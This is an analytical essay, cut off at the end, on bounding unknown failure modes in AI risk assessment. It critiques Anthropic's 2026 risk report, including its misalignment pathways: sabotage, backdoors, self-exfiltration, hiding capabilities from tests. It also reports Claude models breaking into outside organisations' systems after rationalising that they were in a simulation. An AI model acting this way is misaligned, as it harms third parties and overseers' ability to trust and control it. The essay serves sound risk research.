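# Unknown Failure Modes in Catastrophic AI Risk: Can They Be Bounded?

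## What is an unknown unknown, and why is it hard to put into a risk estimate?

An unknown unknown is a possibility that matters to a decision but that the analyst has not thought of. Engineers were using the phrase in the 1950s, and US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld made it famous at a news briefing in 2002 (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, 2016). A known unknown is something the analyst knows they don't know, such as who will win the next World Cup.

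Unknown unknowns matter for advanced AI because risk assessors work from lists. A typical list includes help with biological or cyber weapons, systems that act outside human oversight, and damage to economies or political systems. Assessors estimate how likely and how bad each entry is, then usually add that there may be others. That caveat is hard to use. Assessors might turn it into an upper limit on the total risk or a reason to prefer one policy to another, or it might remain a disclaimer.

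### Hazard, risk and kinds of uncertainty

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define a hazard as a source of danger, while risk includes the chance that the source causes actual harm. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a large risk in a rowboat but a small one on a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't. An unknown unknown is a hazard nobody is aware of, so it lacks that safeguard and any other that someone would have had to build deliberately against it.

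Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that could badly damage or destroy civilisation worldwide. "Existential risk" is the extreme case, in which intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can name the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Deep uncertainty is broader. The RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that connects causes to results, the probabilities of the quantities in the model, or the value of the outcomes. Two people can therefore face deep uncertainty about a danger they can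 both describe. The study adds that factors hard to imagine today may come to dominate the long-term future, and these can include unknown unknowns.

Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, arrange the grades on a scale:

- Determinism: we know everything exactly. Nobody ever gets here.
- Statistical uncertainty: probabilities describe what we don't know well enough.
- Scenario uncertainty: we can describe a range of outcomes, but we understand the mechanisms too poorly to say how likely each one is.
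- Recognised ignorance: we know that we don't understand the mechanisms, and even the basis for writing scenarios is weak.
- Total ignorance: we do not know that we do not know.

They draw the far end of the scale as an arrow, because nobody can tell how far their own ignorance extends. *Don't know, can't know* (2011), an article on risk analysis, instead divides uncertainty into three levels inside a model (about events, parameters and the choice of model) and two outside it. Most of the mathematics of risk was built for the three levels inside the model.

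### Three meanings of one phrase

People say "unknown unknown" about three different situations, and each calls for a different remedy.

An unknown unknown is a route to failure that nobody has listed. Faulkner and colleagues illustrate it with a gambler who has only ever seen European roulette, where the wheel has a single zero. At an American table the ball can also land on 00, an outcome the gambler has never considered. For AI, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give the example of a new failure mode that arises from a combination of factors no one anticipated, with no data or earlier sign of it. They say AI may produce more of these than ordinary machinery does because a capable system can find and exploit ways to fail that its designers missed. Modelling such a system is therefore like modelling a control system whose logic might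 rewrite itself while running.

Another is a route that is on the list but modelled wrongly. This gambler knows about the number 12 but thinks it cannot come up, because it has just come up three times. *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, from the STEPS Centre, compares nuclear regulators' models, which put a large radioactive release at less than once in a million years for a given reactor, with a historical rate of more than once in 4,000 reactor-years, at least 250 times higher. Some of that gap may come from routes nobody had listed, but meltdown itself was on everyone's list. Garrick traces the loss of cooling in Fukushima's Unit 1 to a failure to understand how the safety logic of certain valves worked under degraded conditions.

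People also apply the phrase to a danger that others know about but the analyst does not consider. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have called it perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, not knowing that people had put a rattlesnake in it. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) calls such cases "unknown knowns" and distinguishes them from true unknown unknowns and from events that analysts considered and dismissed as negligible. Such omissions can be ordinary. Garrick complains that nuclear risk assessments leave out things the profession knows how to include, often because the regulations do not require them.

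Asking more people, including people outside the project, will turn up the rattlesnake, but not a failure that nobody has conceived of. Nor does a longer list fix a badly modelled route, which needs a better model. In what follows, a listed failure is one that arises by a route named in the assessment, even if the probability given for it is wrong. An unlisted failure arises by any other route, whether nobody had thought of that route or the analyst hadn't asked someone who had.

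### Why a probability needs a list

Probabilities must add up to one, which they do only over a complete set of mutually exclusive alternatives. In many fields the set is close enough to complete. When a company tests a new drug for liver damage, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, and the open question is how often the drug causes it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast such cases with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, which they argue poses a problem beyond Knight's. Knight's decision-maker lacks only the probabilities, but for frontier AI the list of events is itself uncertain, and in their view "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning".

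*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example that shows how much a missing entry can matter. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella, and all five test positive. Each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20 percent chance if it is careless. The probability of five positives is therefore 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. An inspector who began with even odds should now be more than 99.9999 percent sure that the kitchen is careless.

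The inspector then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. If the inspector had given this possibility a 1 percent probability at the start, the same five results would have raised it to about 98 percent. The inspector was nearly certain about the kitchen because the list of possible explanations left this one out.

The standard repair is a catch-all, an entry for "something else" at the bottom of the list. Write H₁, H₂ and so on for the listed hypotheses, C for the catch-all and E for the evidence. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

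$$P(H_1\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{\sum_i P(E\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)+P(E\mid C)\,P(C)}$$

The list is now complete and the probabilities add up to 1. But the last term depends on the starting probability of "something else" and the probability of the evidence if "something else" is true, and nobody knows how to estimate either. If the inspector's catch-all has a starting probability of 1 percent and P(E | C) can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that the kitchen is careless can be anything from 1.6 percent to almost 100 percent.

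Statisticians argued over this in a discussion published in 1962, which Mayo (2014) reproduces in *G.A. Barnard*. Leonard Savage proposed a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". He granted that the probability of any observation under it would be vague, but thought the hypothesis was usually very improbable. George Barnard asked what the probability was that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley suggested calling the catch-all's probability ε and working on the condition that it was false. Barnard answered that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and that ε could be anything up to one.

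Lindley had a point, because the odds between two listed hypotheses stay the same whatever the catch-all contains. An analyst who only wants to know which of two named failures is likelier can ignore it. A total risk estimate is a different matter. It needs the odds of the listed failures against everything else, and those are the odds that the catch-all leaves open. The philosopher Abner Shimony accordingly advised giving the catch-all no number at all, and Wenmackers and Romeijn follow this line by representing it with a whole set of probability functions. (There are also formal theories of how a reasoner's awareness grows, a puzzle that *Beyond Uncertainty* treats at book length.)

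Kaplan and Garrick are much more optimistic. They were answering a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 US government assessment of nuclear accidents, who distrusted any finite list of scenarios and worried about the ones the analysts had not thought of. Their first reply is that every alternative to nuclear power has the same gap in its risk analysis, so the gap cannot count against reactors alone. This seems hasty, because it assumes that every option leaves equal room for surprise, and there is no reason to expect that when one technology is new and another is familiar.

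Their other, better reply is to treat a risk analysis as a table, with a scenario, its probability and its damage in each row. They add a row called "other" and ask what evidence bears on it. No scenario in that row has happened yet, because it would then have its own row. This fact is always available as evidence, and Bayes' theorem applies to it as it does to any other evidence.

This gets around part of Barnard's objection, because a stated frequency of unlisted failures gives a probability for a run of years without one, whereas "something else" gives no probability for a coin toss. The analyst still needs a starting probability for that frequency and a reason to think that the coming years will resemble past ones. The analyst also has no estimate of the damage. Carpenter and colleagues point out that even the simplest insurance model needs a distribution of losses given that an event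 occurs, and nobody can write one down without some idea of what the event is.

### An invented release decision

In an example with invented figures, a developer can release a new AI model fully, release it in stages, or hold it back. Listed failures have a probability of 0.02 per deployment, and unlisted failures have an unknown probability, u. Each failure the developer does not catch causes a loss of 100 units.

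- Full release: ordinary safeguards catch half of the listed failures, which leaves an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1. They catch no unlisted ones. The total is 1 + 100u.
- Staged release: closer watching catches four-fifths of the listed failures, which leaves 0.4, and the delay costs 2. Staging also catches a share d of the unlisted failures, so the total is 2.4 + 100u(1 − d). Take d to be 0.5 unless stated otherwise.
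- Holding back: the lost benefits cost 8. A tenth of both kinds of failure still gets through, for instance because staff use the model internally or someone steals it. The total is 8.2 + 10u.

| Expected loss | u = 0 | u = 0.01 | u = 0.05 | u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1 | 2 | 6 | 21 |
| Staged release | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Holding back | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 10.2 |

Full and staged release are equally good when 1 + 100u = 2.4 + 50u, or u = 0.028. Staged release and holding back are equally good when 2.4 + 50u = 8.2 + 10u, or u = 0.145. Full release is therefore best when u is below 0.028, staged release when u is between 0.028 and 0.145, and holding back when u is above 0.145. Both thresholds change if d changes.

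The developer's only direct evidence about u is that eighteen earlier comparable deployments had no unlisted failure. This is the sort of evidence Kaplan and Garrick would enter in their "other" row, and it is compatible with values of u both above and below 0.028.

### Four things an analysis can deliver

An analyst could give the developer a single number. If the best guess for u is 0.01, full release has an expected loss of 2 and is the best option. But the 2 alone doesn't show the developer that it depends on a guess, or that the loss would be 6 if u were 0.05. Kaplan and Garrick distrusted single numbers even for listed scenarios. A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same average loss, so they wanted a whole curve of probability against damage, and preferably a family of curves to show how unsure the analyst is.

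An interval represents the uncertainty about u better than a single value does. For AI risk, Wisakanto and colleagues similarly recommend expressing likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than as exact values. If u lies between 0 and 0.15, the expected loss is 1 to 16 for full release, 2.4 to 9.9 for staged release and 8.2 to 9.7 for holding back. Each option has the lowest expected loss for some value of u in this interval, so the developer needs another rule to choose between them.

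The analyst could also describe the conditions under which a policy fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast their planning method with the usual practice of describing a best-estimate future. In the 2003 RAND study, computers search large sets of possible futures for counterexamples to a favoured plan. For the developer, the result would be that full release stops being the best choice once u passes 0.028. No one has to assign u a probability to reach this result, and people who disagree about u can all accept it, though they may still disagree about whether u is above 0.028. The description also covers only conditions that someone has put into the model, and it covers u only because the example includes it.

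The analyst could instead recommend a safety margin, which means acting as if the risk were higher than estimated. Wisakanto and colleagues call for an "ample buffer" against unknown unknowns. Suppose the developer's estimate of u is 0.01. Full release is still the best choice if the developer doubles the estimate to 0.02, but tripling it to 0.03 makes a staged release better. The decision depends on the size of the buffer, which the analyst can't determine from the list of known failures.

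## How do AI developers deal with failures they have not thought of?

Some AI developers now publish risk assessments of their own models, and each has to deal somehow with failures the developer hasn't thought of. A detailed example is Anthropic's 186-page August *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes these reports under its own safety policy and plans one every three to six months. The August report covers its models as of 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. It addresses three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part has the most formal argument and is where Anthropic tries to account for what it doesn't know.

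### How Anthropic divides up the harm

Anthropic starts from the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned computations in these models, after its safeguards have prevented what they can. It divides that total into three parts. In symbols,

$$H = H_{\text{listed}} + H_{\text{unlisted}} + H_{\text{engineered}}$$

Here H-listed is the harm that unintended misalignment causes through one of eight named pathways, and H-unlisted is the harm it causes through any other pathway. H-engineered is the harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose.

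The eight pathways fall into four pairs. A model could harm safety research by holding back effort in general or undermining particular projects. It could help future misaligned models through backdoors in code or poisoned training data. It could escape control by copying itself to outside computers or running undetected inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

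Anthropic then splits H-listed by the kind of misalignment behind it. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists, and "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. It is "pervasive" if it appears over a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic's ratings are verbal:

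| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (there are examples) | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with probability | Low |

The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the decomposition is true by definition but doubts that it is very useful, because nobody can measure its terms. It does show that, for unknown pervasive misalignment, the product is small only if the probability is tiny, since the harm has no rating and the safeguards are only somewhat likely to work.

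"Unknown" has a narrow meaning here. Severe misalignment is defined as misalignment that could act through a listed pathway. Anthropic doesn't know whether its models have it, but it knows what it is looking for, so this is a known unknown. Failures through pathways that nobody has named all fall under H-unlisted, which gets a separate and much shorter argument.

### Would anyone have noticed?

Most of the reasoning about the listed pathways depends on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. The evidence is that the models do badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out that the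 argument is circular, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them.

Claim 3 is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence, and gives each a strength of its own:

- Earlier models ("unlikely"). Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and Model 2 in much the same way as their less capable predecessors, so they should behave in similar ways. Severe pervasive misalignment in the predecessors would have come to light, and none did.
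- Models made misaligned on purpose ("somewhat unlikely"). Anthropic has trained such models as experiments. It doubts that ordinary training would produce misalignment on that scale, and the misbehaviour it saw was not subtle. The company became less confident of this after the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which followed a series of failures at its rival OpenAI.
- The training process ("somewhat unlikely"). A model that misbehaved widely in use would probably have misbehaved during training too.
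- The alignment assessment ("unlikely"). Tests gave misalignment many chances to show itself. Anthropic thinks that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines them, and that it has not fitted its models to the tests.

Each of the four supports at most "unlikely", yet together they are supposed to support "very unlikely". That would be fair if they were independent, but all four depend to some degree on misalignment leaving visible signs, which greatly weakens the support for "very unlikely".

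Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned before anyone checks, and that each of four checks would miss the misalignment one time in ten. If the checks fail independently, all four miss it with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, and four clean results reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1 in 90,000. Now add a 10 percent chance that a misaligned model could hide from all four checks. The probability of four clean results from a misaligned model is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.1, and the chance of misalignment after the clean results is about 1 in 91. A fifth check of the same kind would hardly change it. Adding more checks can't raise Anthropic's confidence in Claim 3 much above its confidence in Claim 1.

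The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. It also lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which weakens the argument from earlier models. Mowshowitz expects such jumps. A system that understands the consequences of getting caught has no reason to misbehave until it might succeed, so its behavior could change well after it gains the ability.

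Misbehaviour can also go unnoticed simply because nobody looks for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July 2026. Its first search had missed the fourth, which dated from January, so it found that case only in August.

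Before the fourth case was public, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office noted that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In one incident, according to Anthropic's description quoted in the letter, Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if its environment were real, and then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

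The reasoning was there to read, so the incidents are poor evidence against Claim 1. They do weaken the step from "the model could not have hidden it" to "we would have known", which also requires someone to look in the right place at the right time. The damage to Claim 3 is limited, because pervasive misalignment would leave traces nearly everywhere, and a company could miss many of them and still find some. The damage is worse for Claim 4, that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low, because the traces of such misalignment would by definition be rare. In support of Claim 4, Anthropic offers weaker versions of the same arguments and adds that a model would have to get a long series of things right to cause a catastrophe, which current models are not capable enough to do. Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion is probably true but the case for it is weak, amounting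 mostly to "our experience suggests this".

The safeguards have the same problem. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to make many harmful attempts, and that the company would probably catch at least one and could then act. For unknown pervasive misalignment, it claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm (Claim 6). Mowshowitz rejects even this. If pervasive misalignment exists and is still unknown, the company's oversight has already failed, and its estimate of how well oversight would limit the damage is out of date. The probability and the unprevented share are separate factors in the formula, but a single mistake about oversight would raise both.

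### Are eight pathways enough?

Anthropic addresses H-unlisted in Claim 7, that its threat modelling is sufficient. The company argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these eight pathways, and that for each it has a strong case that the harm is unlikely or that safeguards would stop it. This argument takes about two pages, compared with twelve for Claim 3. In the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), "Other pathways" took about one page.

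If competent people search hard and find eight pathways, probably fewer remain unlisted than if they had not searched. But the argument includes no estimate of how many remain or how bad they would be. In the invented release decision above, Claim 7 would mean that u, the probability of an unlisted failure, is low. The developer needs to know whether u is above or below 0.028, and "low" could describe either.

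Mowshowitz makes a sharper objection by analogy with machine learning, where researchers measure how well a model has learned by testing it on held-out data, meaning data they kept out of its training. A company that lists eight dangers and then builds defences against those eight has no held-out dangers to test them on. Its success shows how well it handles dangers it has prepared for, not surprises. This seems right, and it suggests a better test. Anthropic could ask outsiders to devise pathways and test its existing safeguards against them before anyone adjusts the safeguards. Good results on pathways the designers had never seen would be some evidence about H-unlisted, though only for the sorts of surprises the outsiders could imagine.

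Anthropic's definitions exclude some failures from the sum entirely, so even H-unlisted doesn't cover them. Anthropic counts a computation as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles that Anthropic has written for Claude. As Mowshowitz reads the report, this leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. Anthropic's description of the threat in February was broader and included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". Mowshowitz relays an example from the AI researcher Nate Soares: a model that is careless when it starts other agents or trains a new model could produce a misaligned system without being misaligned itself.

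The break-ins show that the line is hard to draw in practice. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin. Calvin writes that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from this claim. On the company's original reading, a model that breaks into a real organisation's computers might contribute nothing to H.

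The remaining part of the sum, H-engineered, is rated low under Claim 8. Anthropic argues that capable misalignment would be hard to plant without detection, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. But Mowshowitz points out that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and get a much worse result than they intended.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" in a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, and again in February 2026. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview still rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

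Anthropic maintains that its claims "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose the higher rating out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. Cyberattacks are not among the report's three dangers, and the break-ins do not fit neatly into any of the eight pathways, but they made the company trust its own analysis less. The formula has no term for that trust, so Anthropic manually raised the final rating by one step. This safety margin, like those described above, is probably better than none, but the report does not show why it should be one step instead of two.

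A sum of harms can't be smaller than its largest part. Mowshowitz notes that because Claim 8 rates engineered misalignment "low", the total could not be "very low", whatever the other claims established. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", but doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. If they don't, it is hard to show that a rating is wrong. Anthropic's February report does give a rough scale for the size of the harm, since it prioritizes sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by something like half. It has no matching scale for how probable the sabotage is.

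Anthropic's models normally run with filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months the filters were not running on the company's exchanges with contractors. After discovering the gap, Anthropic corrected its February rating for this danger from very low to low and concluded that the gap made it more likely that there were "similar issues unknown to us".

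Help with weapons was a listed danger, so this was a listed failure that Anthropic had modelled wrongly, by assuming that a safeguard was on when it was off. The inference about other problems is still sound, because a company that finds a serious gap after eleven months learns that its checks can miss such gaps, and should raise its estimate of how many others they have missed. Kaplan and Garrick wanted this sort of reasoning for their "other" row, but their only evidence was the absence of surprises, whereas Anthropic had a surprise. The correction also came six months late, and anyone who relied on the February rating in the meantime counted one safeguard too many.

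### What outside reviewers made of it

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of these reports since the pilot. It usually finds that Anthropic's conclusion is right but the argument for it is not good enough.

The clearest case is the February section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) found that the company had relied on a staff survey with a sample that was too small and answer choices that were too coarse, and had counted one missing response as a "no". On the published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

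METR also found a gap in the list. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI took over research completely, but had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before that. By August Anthropic was using an early-warning threshold that does cover partial automation, set at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and judged that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data from Anthropic, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is less useful as a warning if two well-informed parties can't agree on whether it has been crossed.

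METR had doubts about the "we would have noticed" argument on misalignment from the start. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) questioned whether misaligned reasoning would have become obvious in Anthropic's evaluations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Mowshowitz discusses it under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

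Reviewers keep accepting a conclusion while rejecting its proof. In the February case they had good reason to, because they had evidence that the model lacked the necessary abilities. Such evidence is unusually useful for dealing with unforeseen failures, because analysts don't have to list every route to failure if they can show that all of them need something the model lacks. For example, if a model can't carry out long technical projects on its own, no plan that needs such a project will succeed, including plans nobody has thought of. Anthropic reasoned this way in February, when it wrote that sabotage would be very unlikely from closely supervised models that could not reliably do complex technical work.

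The advantage disappears as models improve. Axios quotes the August report as expressing less confidence about Model 2 than earlier reports had about their models, because Anthropic's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once a developer can't show that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, it has to argue that the model is well-behaved or well-guarded, and it has to do so separately for each route to catastrophe. The list of routes therefore matters most for the most capable models, with which people also have the least experience.

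### Safety cases and the doubts left over

Other industries have a standard form for such arguments, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, much as Anthropic does with its eight claims.

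The form makes leftover doubts easier to see, but a developer still has to gather evidence until a doubt shrinks, explain why it is tolerable, or add a margin to cover it. Anthropic names four doubts in its misalignment section. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, models may be aware of being tested more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Listing these doubts is useful, but they overlap. A model that had learned to recognise tests would make several of them true at once, so a reader who treated them as four small, separate risks would underestimate them. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection without changing its conclusion.

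OpenAI has been more cautious about claiming to have a safety case at all. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It would like this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It says "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to be as rigorous as the aviation and nuclear industries. An aircraft engineer can reuse much of the last aircraft's safety case because a new aircraft fails in mostly familiar ways. If each new level of AI capability brings its own ways to fail, an AI developer can't reuse even a good safety case with the same confidence.

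Asking for the documentation before training continues is a real change, since an assessment made just before release does not cover what could go wrong earlier. Legal definitions also affect which failures developers assess. OpenAI's governance framework for meeting Californian and EU rules covers catastrophic risks under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to internal models only in some cases, and then only for risks that result from getting around oversight. A system like Anthropic's Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release, would fall under that narrower coverage.

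The three parts of OpenAI's guidelines are technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Investigations deal with unforeseen failures only after they happen, when they can be added to the list of known failures. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's approach as "defense in depth", with contained environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protections after release. Containment doesn't depend on knowing what a model might try, so if it holds, it stops every failure that needs access to the outside world, including unforeseen ones.

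In the invented release decision, this is d, the share of unlisted failures that a staged release catches. With d at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the total for staged release is 2.4 + 10u, and it overtakes full release at a u of about 0.016, a little over half the earlier threshold. A developer who knows its containment works can therefore justify caution on a weaker suspicion of unlisted failures. But d is also an estimate and can be wrong in the same way as the rest of the analysis. In all four of Anthropic's break-ins, for example, the people running the tests believed the models had no internet access.

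## How complete are lists of what could go wrong?

The completeness of a list is the share of the real risk that comes from the failures on it. In the invented release decision, where every uncaught failure is equally bad, completeness is 0.02/(0.02 + u). Full release is the best option only if u is below 0.028, meaning the list covers more than about 42 percent of the total probability of failure. Anthropic also makes a claim about this share when it says its eight pathways are sufficient, but it gives no number.

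Psychologists have found that people are bad at spotting what is missing from a list, though looking for gaps is the easiest way to judge whether it is complete.

### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into branches of possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of a 1978 paper) used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven branches: a weak battery, faults in the starting, ignition and fuel systems, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics did the same using the tree with three branches removed.

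The cases from the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only half the expected amount. The error was much larger among people who weren't mechanics. In an invented example, mechanics with the full tree put 30 cases in the three branches and 10 in "all other problems". Mechanics with the short tree should then put 40 in "all other problems", but an increase half as large gives 25. The other 15 cases go to the branches they can still see, so those causes look more common than before.

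The experiment compares mechanics' estimates with those of other mechanics, not with repair records. It shows that removing branches distorts the estimates, but the estimates from the full tree may have been wrong too.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation. In this theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Write s(A) for the support for a description A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

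$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

If A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then s(A) is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂), and usually less. Unpacking a description (naming its parts) therefore makes it seem more probable, and unpacking the alternative makes it seem less probable. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Once the ignition branch is removed, "all other problems" includes ignition faults, but the phrase does little to bring them to mind. The catch-all in an AI risk assessment is about as vague as a description can be, so its support should be very low.

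Tversky and Koehler also report that the effect is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The mechanics judged frequencies, as a number of cases out of 100. Someone who estimates the probability of a single unprecedented catastrophe may well do worse.

### Does the effect hold up?

Later researchers named the effect "pruning bias". In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches. This result is consistent with the difference between mechanics and other people in the original study.

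The cause is less clear. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Each would call for a different remedy. Prompts would help people who can't think of causes, but readers who trust the tree too much need a warning about its author. People tend to trust documents like a long risk report from a leading AI company.

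In a related effect called partition dependence, the way someone divides up the possibilities changes the probabilities people give them. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated earlier experiments on this effect, using methods fixed in advance. It found a weaker effect in several of the original scenarios and no consistent support for the effect in others. Categories do affect estimates, but how much depends a lot on the setting.

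This matters for anyone who wants to use the mechanics' result to correct an estimate. A developer who guesses from the list of known failures that u is 0.015 will choose full release. If that guess is half of what it should be, u is 0.03 and a staged release is better. But there is no evidence that the factor of two carries over from cars to AI. The mechanics knew about ignition systems but failed to think of them, so for them the missing branches were what Aven calls unknown knowns. An AI risk assessor may have no such knowledge to recall. The experiments give good reason to think that a catch-all judged by eye is too small, but they don't reliably show by how much.

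### Lengthening the list on purpose

One way to extend a list that is too short is to pay people to add to it. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure for this, which they call dark speculation. They want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has happened.

They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that "God alone knows". Events can move only in one direction, from unimagined to imagined to observed, and they assume that nobody ever forgets one. Total risk is the sum of the risks from the three groups.

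Within each part, losses consist of a gradual drift and sudden jumps, which are the catastrophes. Jumps occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes an average loss of ξ, so the expected loss from jumps is λξ a year. The procedure covers only jumps and excludes gradual harm by design. That is a sizeable omission for AI, because some of the feared damage to economies and political systems might be gradual.

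Each round of the procedure has five steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed story that ends in a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch for real catastrophes and update their estimates for those.
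4. The agency combines the estimates into a new total.
5. The agency publishes the story and the new total, then starts again.

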